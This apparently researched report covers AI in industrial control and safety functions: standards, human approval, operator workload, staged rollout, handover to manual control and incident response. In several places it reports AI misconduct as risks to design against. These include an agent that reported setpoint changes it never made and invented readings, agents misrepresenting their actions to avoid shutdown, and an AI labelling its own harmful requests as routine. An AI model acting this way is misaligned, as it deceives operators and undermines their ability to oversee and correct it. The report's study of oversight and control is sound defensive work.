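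Finally, an AI may write the safety logic that an engineer then approves and loads. The AI might take a vessel's maximum pressure from the wrong data sheet, as 8 bar instead of 5, and set the trip point at 7 bar. The program could still be free of bugs and pass every test the AI wrote for it. If the same AI also wrote the ordinary control program, both could contain the same mistake. An engineer who compares the program only with the AI's own specification won't find the mistake. The tests and trip points should come from the plant's hazard analysis, and someone who didn't use the AI should check them.

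The draft software part of the next edition of IEC 61508 includes requirements for tools that help develop or configure safety systems, according to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. An AI that writes safety logic would presumably be such a tool.

### Should AI be part of a safety function?

The December 2025 guide advises against letting language models make safety decisions, mainly because they are unreliable and invent answers. CISA and its partners add that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that auditors may struggle to trace an AI's decisions.

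The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 has a narrower ban on artificial intelligence (AI), which applies to certain programmable controllers that owners choose for SIL 2 functions on the basis of past use. The scope of such a ban depends on the definition of AI. The December guide classes some conventional safety systems as AI even though they don't use machine learning, and nobody proposes removing those systems.

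Standards bodies are meanwhile working out how to allow some AI in safety functions. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes risks and methods for three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps to develop safety functions. According to DIN, the German standards institute, the report is meant to help developers apply AI appropriately as part of safety functions. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to add requirements for the same three uses, according to DIN's project description.

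TS 22440 appears to be unfinished. The comment period on its third part, which gives examples, closed on 10 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed that part as a project. The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on its general part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

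The draft general part of IEC 61508 sorts AI software into technology classes. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* explains that the standard would apply directly to class I, but to class II only together with the extra requirements of TS 22440. The new edition could therefore appear before TS 22440, which it relies on. It is less clear how the standard would apply to class III, because the scope of the software part mentions this class but the general part applies safety integrity levels only to the hardware that runs class III software. Neither scope assigns language models to a class.

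Research on certification often relies on proving the safety of something other than the AI. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a certification route for cars that resembles the Simplex design, with a verified monitor and a safe state around an AI component that can remain hard to verify. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that conventional safety standards have not addressed the particular features of machine learning, and describes structured safety arguments that also cover the system around the model.

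Testing alone is unlikely to show that an AI model is reliable enough to perform a safety function. To be 95% confident that a safety function fails less than once in 100 demands, engineers would need about 300 independent demands without a failure. At one demand every ten years, a single plant would take about 3,000 years to produce them. Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from thousands of similar valves, but a model trained for one plant has no such record, and retraining it may make earlier results irrelevant.

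The objection to language models is therefore strong where a conventional instrument can do the job, such as comparing a pressure with 3.75 bar. The case for AI is better where no simple sensor can detect the danger, as when a camera has to recognise a person in a machine's path. A cautious design would let the AI request a trip but never block, delay or reset one. The conventional protection would then still work if the AI missed a danger, though a false detection would cause an unnecessary shutdown.

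### What an SIS does not prevent

An SIS protects only against hazards that someone identified beforehand. IEC 61511 requires a hazard assessment that covers start-up, shutdown, maintenance and normal operation, but no assessment can cover an unsuspected reaction like the one at Moerdijk. An assessment made before the AI was installed may also rest on assumptions that no longer hold, for example that an operator changes one setpoint at a time. CISA and its partners recommend adding the AI's failure states, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, to the plant's safety procedures.

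Trips are also expensive. After a trip, the process normally stays in its safe state until someone resets the system, and restarting a plant can itself be dangerous. Two false trips a year with two days of downtime each would stop production for four days a year. Adding a second sensor that can trip the plant by itself makes a missed danger less likely, but roughly doubles the false trips caused by sensors. The safety specification therefore has to include a maximum rate of false trips. If trips become too frequent, staff may start using bypasses to keep the plant running.

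Most of the damage an AI can do occurs without any measurement reaching a trip point. IEC 61511 is meant to protect workers, the public and the environment, and its use to protect equipment is optional (IEC, 2016). An AI could spoil every batch by holding the vessel at 3.4 bar, or wear out a valve in a year by moving it too often, without setting off the alarm or the SIS.

A trip can even cause the loss the owner most wants to avoid. If an AI starts to overfill a town's water tank, an SIS can stop the pumps before the tank overflows. But if the AI's errors keep tripping the pumps, the town may run out of water even though the SIS has worked correctly every time.

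## Human approval and the return to manual control

When a safety system shuts down the pumps that fill a town's water tank, someone still has to find out why and keep the town supplied. People can also step in earlier, by approving an AI's proposed actions or by stopping it partway. How well this works depends on how much time and information they have and whether they have practised.

### Approval, supervision and review

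With approval, the AI proposes an action, which takes effect only if an operator accepts it. With supervision, the AI acts by itself while an operator watches and can interrupt it. With review, someone examines the log afterwards, perhaps the next morning.

Supervision prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

An inflow of 0.05 m³/s raises the water in the factory's buffer tank from 3.9 metres to the 4.0-metre limit in 20 seconds. An operator who glances at the screen every few minutes will miss the rise. If the level in the town's much larger tank rises by 0.2 metres an hour, it takes four hours to go from 3 metres to the safe limit of 3.8 metres, which leaves the operator plenty of time to step in.

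Whether human approval is practical depends on how long the plant can wait for an answer. Approval works well for new control logic, which may do damage within a second of loading but can usually wait a few days to be loaded. A person can't approve each change for a fan that needs a new speed every second.

| | Staff can undo the effects | Staff can't undo the effects |
|---|---|---|
| The decision can wait | Supervision, or review for small changes. Example: raising the town tank's setpoint by 0.1 metres | Approval. Example: releasing treated wastewater into a river |
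| The decision can't wait | Enforced limits, then review. Example: adjusting a fan every second | Fixed rules that engineers approved in advance. Example: venting an overpressured vessel |

Many actions can be reversed only for a limited time. If a four-metre tank has a level setpoint of five metres, an operator can prevent an overflow only by correcting the setpoint before the water reaches the top.

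Reviewing logs afterwards is too late to stop a single bad action, but it can reveal a pattern. If an AI holds the town's water tank at 2.5 metres every evening to save electricity, no single change looks worth rejecting. Someone who reads a month of logs may notice that the tank is low every evening, which could leave too little water to fight a large fire.

A proposed change can go out of date before an operator approves it. If the AI proposes a change at 10:00 and the operator approves it at 10:40, the tank may have filled in the meantime. The control system should therefore discard old requests and check the limits again just before it carries out an approved one.

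The operator also needs information that doesn't come from the AI. On the air-handling plant described earlier, an agent reported setpoint changes it had not made and invented readings to match. An approval screen should therefore show readings taken directly from the plant. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. They also suggest asking for AI output that documents how the system reached its decision, but leave open whether today's explanation tools are adequate for OT.

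### How much one operator can check

Suppose an AI sends an operator 40 approval requests an hour and each takes two minutes to check properly. An operator who did nothing else could check 30 an hour, so the queue would grow by ten an hour. At the end of an eight-hour shift, 80 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait 2 hours and 40 minutes before an operator began checking it.

The operator would probably keep up by checking less. If her other duties leave 15 minutes an hour for approvals, she has 22.5 seconds for each request. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, she sees a harmful one about every 25 hours, after approving 999 good ones, so she is unlikely to keep reading them all carefully.

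Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It can lead an operator to accept a bad proposal, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it. CISA and its partners warn of both errors. They expect heavy reliance on AI to reduce operators' awareness of what the plant is doing, and say staff may misinterpret AI output and act wrongly on it.

They don't quantify these risks, and figures from related fields are only suggestive. Users of one coding agent, for example, approved 93% of its permission prompts. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of industrial security, human operators noticed 20% of the reported cyber incidents, while dedicated detection platforms found 38%. Operators may be better at noticing an AI's mistakes, because intruders try to stay hidden.

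Alarms compete for the same attention. If an AI raises ten false alarms an hour and each takes a minute to dismiss, they use up ten of the operator's 15 minutes. The average also understates the peak load, because a disturbance in the plant tends to produce alarms and unusual AI proposals at once. One remedy is to make the AI hand over to conventional control when the alarm rate passes a set level, so that its requests stop when the operator is busiest.

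Asking for fewer approvals also helps. Suppose 36 of the 40 hourly requests are small changes within tight limits, and the other four account for 90% of the harmful requests. If only those four need approval, an operator can spend two minutes on each, or eight minutes an hour. If she catches 90% of the harmful requests she checks at that pace, she stops 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all harmful requests. If she had to rush through all 40, she might stop only 30%. Both catch rates are assumptions, but asking for fewer approvals would still stop more harmful requests even if she caught 80% while rushing.

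This depends on sorting the requests correctly. A fixed program should do the sorting, because an AI that labels its own requests may label a harmful one as routine. The program also has to add up small changes, or the AI could raise the tank level by half a metre in steps too small to need approval.

An owner can measure how well approval works by mixing bad requests in with the real ones, with a block that stops them from running even if the operator approves them. If the operator rejects 12 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Even this rough estimate is better than assuming that the operator catches every bad request.

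### Should AI ever act without approval?

CISA and its partners advise owners to limit how far AI actively controls operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. Operators know things that aren't in the data, they may notice errors in the AI's performance, and taking part keeps them in practice for emergencies. The agencies add that people remain responsible for functional safety whatever tools they use.

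Safety is a stronger argument for human approval than delays are. An AI model may be too slow for a fast control loop, which is a reason to keep it out of such loops altogether. Adding a person doesn't solve the problem, because a person is even slower.

The agencies' advice also stops short of a ban, since they use the word "limit". For AI that updates control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person steps in. Letting the AI act alone between those interventions seems compatible with this advice.

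ASD's ACSC and its partners are stricter about agents and would confine them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including susceptibility to planted instructions, and every tool or data source connected to an agent gives attackers another way in. The agencies warn that one component's error can spread to later steps, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. Security tools and standards for agents are still immature, and rules written for human staff don't always work for software. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task before giving it to an agent.

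Some owners already let AI control equipment without a person approving each action. Google did this with its data centres' cooling, and ENEOS Materials does it with a distillation column. The argument for closed-loop control is that software makes frequent small corrections more consistently than a tired person does, while fixed limits restrict the effects of its mistakes. ENEOS Materials reports savings over manual control, but that doesn't show that the AI would outperform a well-tuned conventional controller.

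The disagreement is narrower than it looks because the May 2026 guide is mainly about language-model agents, not narrow controllers like the one at ENEOS Materials. The case for requiring approval is strongest when an action's safety depends on something the AI can't measure. For example, an operator may know that a repair crew is working inside a pipe. If the danger depends on something a sensor can measure, such as a water level, a program can check it faster and more reliably than the operator can.

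### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

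The Act doesn't require approval of every action, so supervision may be enough if the operator has time to intervene. It is less clear whether the rules cover an AI that only reduces pumping costs. The Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose malfunction endangers people or property, but one of its recitals describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function.

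The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An owner should check the current legal text before planning around either date.

### From observing to acting

An owner can give an AI control in stages, beginning away from the plant. CISA and its partners recommend starting on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations allow quick changes, and then running more realistic trials with real controllers connected to the test system. The AI should move to the working plant for further testing only after enough of these tests. For the town's tank, the stages at the plant might look like this.

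| Stage | What the AI does | Evidence for moving to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Records a proposed setpoint every 15 minutes, which nobody uses | Proposals stay within limits in summer and winter, and when a sensor fails |
| Advise | Shows the proposal to an operator, who decides whether to enter it | Engineers have fixed the causes of rejected proposals, and operators catch most planted errors |
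| Act narrowly | Sends setpoints between 2.9 and 3.1 metres during the day shift | The limits block few commands, the tank runs at least as well as before, and every crew has practised taking over |
| Act more widely | Sends setpoints between 2.5 and 3.5 metres at any hour | Monitoring continues |

Each stage provides evidence that the previous one could not. While the AI only observes, its proposals never reach the plant, so nobody learns how the plant would have responded. In the advisory stage, a high acceptance rate may mean that the proposals are good or that operators have stopped checking them. Operators' reasons for rejecting proposals are more informative, as are tests of whether they catch deliberately inserted errors.

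Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 proposals is harmful requires 3,000 harmless ones. Collecting them takes about a month at one proposal every 15 minutes, but more than eight years at one a day. In the slower case, the owner would have to rely much more on simulation and on limits. Even 3,000 proposals from a mild April provide little evidence of how the system would behave in a heatwave.

The AI's access should expand slowly, with an engineer deciding on each extension, but a program can remove it as soon as a threshold is crossed. CISA and its partners recommend setting safety and performance thresholds below which a plant returns to non-AI systems. At the tank, the triggers might be three refused commands in an hour, a disagreement of more than 5 centimetres between two level sensors, or two missed updates in a row. A person should then decide when the AI gets its access back, so that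 control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

The AI should go back a stage after a change such as a new version of the model or a new pump, or after a warning from the supplier, even if nothing has gone wrong. The agencies want suppliers to tell their customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and an owner could write this requirement into the contract.

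### Taking control back

If the demand forecast for the town's tank freezes at 2 a.m. and the AI keeps requesting more water, the first step is to detect the fault. The AI may not report it, since a frozen forecast can look like steady overnight demand. A separate program should therefore check the age of the data and whether the tank's water level is changing as expected.

The next step is to cut off the AI's write access and delete any queued commands. If staff correct the setpoint first, the AI may later change it back. It can keep its read access, because its record of what it was trying to do may help explain the fault.

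The plant then either keeps the last setting or switches to another controller. Keeping the last setting avoids a sudden change, but here that setting was too high, so the PLC should return to its default of 3 metres.

A handover is harder if the AI was driving the valve directly and the conventional controller had been running unused in the background. Part of that controller's calculation adds up past error. Suppose the level stayed 0.2 metres below its setpoint for an hour while the AI was in charge, and the constant for this part is 0.05 per metre-minute. By the handover, the accumulated term would be

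0.05 × 0.2 × 60 = 0.6

so the valve would open by an extra 60% of its range. Engineers prevent this by making the idle controller follow the valve's actual position, so that it takes over from there.

After the handover, staff restore the known settings. CISA and its partners recommend keeping a record of a known good state, so that owners know when to restore from a backup. The AI may have changed more than the setpoint, perhaps an alarm limit or a pump schedule, so staff have to compare each value with the record, which must be stored where the AI can't change it. Restoring everything at once can cause trouble, because settings that suited the plant at midnight may not suit it at 3 a.m. with one pump out of service.

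If conventional control isn't working either, operators have to run the plant by hand, reading gauges on site, opening and closing valves, and coordinating by phone or radio. This takes a lot of people. A waterworks that keeps one person at each of three pumping stations for 48 hours has to fill 18 eight-hour shifts.

### How many plants could run by hand

Few plants seem ready for sustained manual operation. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15% of respondents in the SANS survey said they could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours if they lost their central control system, and another 34% said they could do so partially.

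That is much worse than losing an AI. If an AI that adjusts setpoints fails, the plant can usually return to conventional automation without anyone operating valves by hand. The 15% figure therefore overstates the danger from an ordinary AI failure. It applies more directly if an agent has damaged the control logic, or if the owner removed the conventional controller because the AI made it seem unnecessary.

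Security executives were far more optimistic than practitioners. SANS asked the executives separately what would happen if an attacker fully compromised their company's office IT. All who answered expected production to continue, 62% temporarily on manual controls and 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the two groups answered different questions and, as Hinton notes, SANS doesn't say how many executives responded.

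The executives' answers about exercises are more worrying. Enterprise IT security staff must attend 83% of their tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an emergency, but plant managers and frontline engineers and operators, who would have to run the process by hand, must attend only 58%. Hinton also reports that 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them. Among organisations that test yearly and include control systems in their continuity plans, 46% expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Nobody has checked these estimates against real recoveries, and well-run companies may both test more and recover faster.

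Knowledge can also depend on very few people. In the same survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk. AI could make this worse. CISA and its partners warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. If an AI is out of use for two days a year and five crews share the six shifts, each crew gets little more than one shift of practice a year. Owners who want operators to keep their skills have to schedule manual running, preferably in daylight and with the AI ready to resume.

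*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition on 17 November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and argues that keeping essential services running should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. It cites the survey's 15% figure, according to *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, a post on the blog The IT Nerd (2026). John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told the blog that the advice is good but overlooks how hard old plants are to change. Some systems can't be isolated without serious operational problems. Drills can be difficult for the same reason, so a plant that can't safely switch to manual control for a test may have to practise on a simulator or during a planned outage.

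### Preparing for an AI incident

US agencies have begun to write procedures for incidents that an AI causes by itself. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies use the term "super intelligence (SI) agents" for systems that can act on their own in pursuit of a goal. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

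They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's policies, controls or security measures. One of their examples is an agent that manipulates physical actuators without authorisation. A near-miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Recording near-misses would be especially useful in plants, where operators often correct a problem before it becomes a reportable incident.

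A plant would need a wider definition of a control incident, though. NIST, NSA and CISA don't treat planted instructions as the main cause of one, because an agent acting on them is following someone's orders. The energy-saving pump controller might not count either, since it broke no written rule when it left the machines short of water. An operator facing an overheating machine or a flooding tank has the same first job whatever the cause, so the procedure for the first ten minutes shouldn't depend on it.

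For the preparation stage, the agencies recommend a policy that sets out the response to each defined scenario, software that enforces the policy automatically, and a way to block or terminate an agent quickly. They also want clear criteria for incident severity, and drills that cover everything from detection to reporting. Owners should expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors often. Using AI to test the controls is acceptable only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems, which would rule out most live plants.

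Staff should preserve evidence and stop the unwanted activity, but in a plant these can conflict, because restoring a controller from a backup may erase the record of what the AI did. If the process is stable, staff can copy the logs and the current control program first. If it isn't, they have to restore control and accept that the record may be lost, which is a good reason to send logs to another machine continuously. The agencies then want the organisation to verify and strengthen its containment before the agent resumes work.

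NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, which also covered harm from malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Meanwhile, a waterworks that buys an AI controller has to settle in the contract who will be on call if the forecast stops updating overnight.
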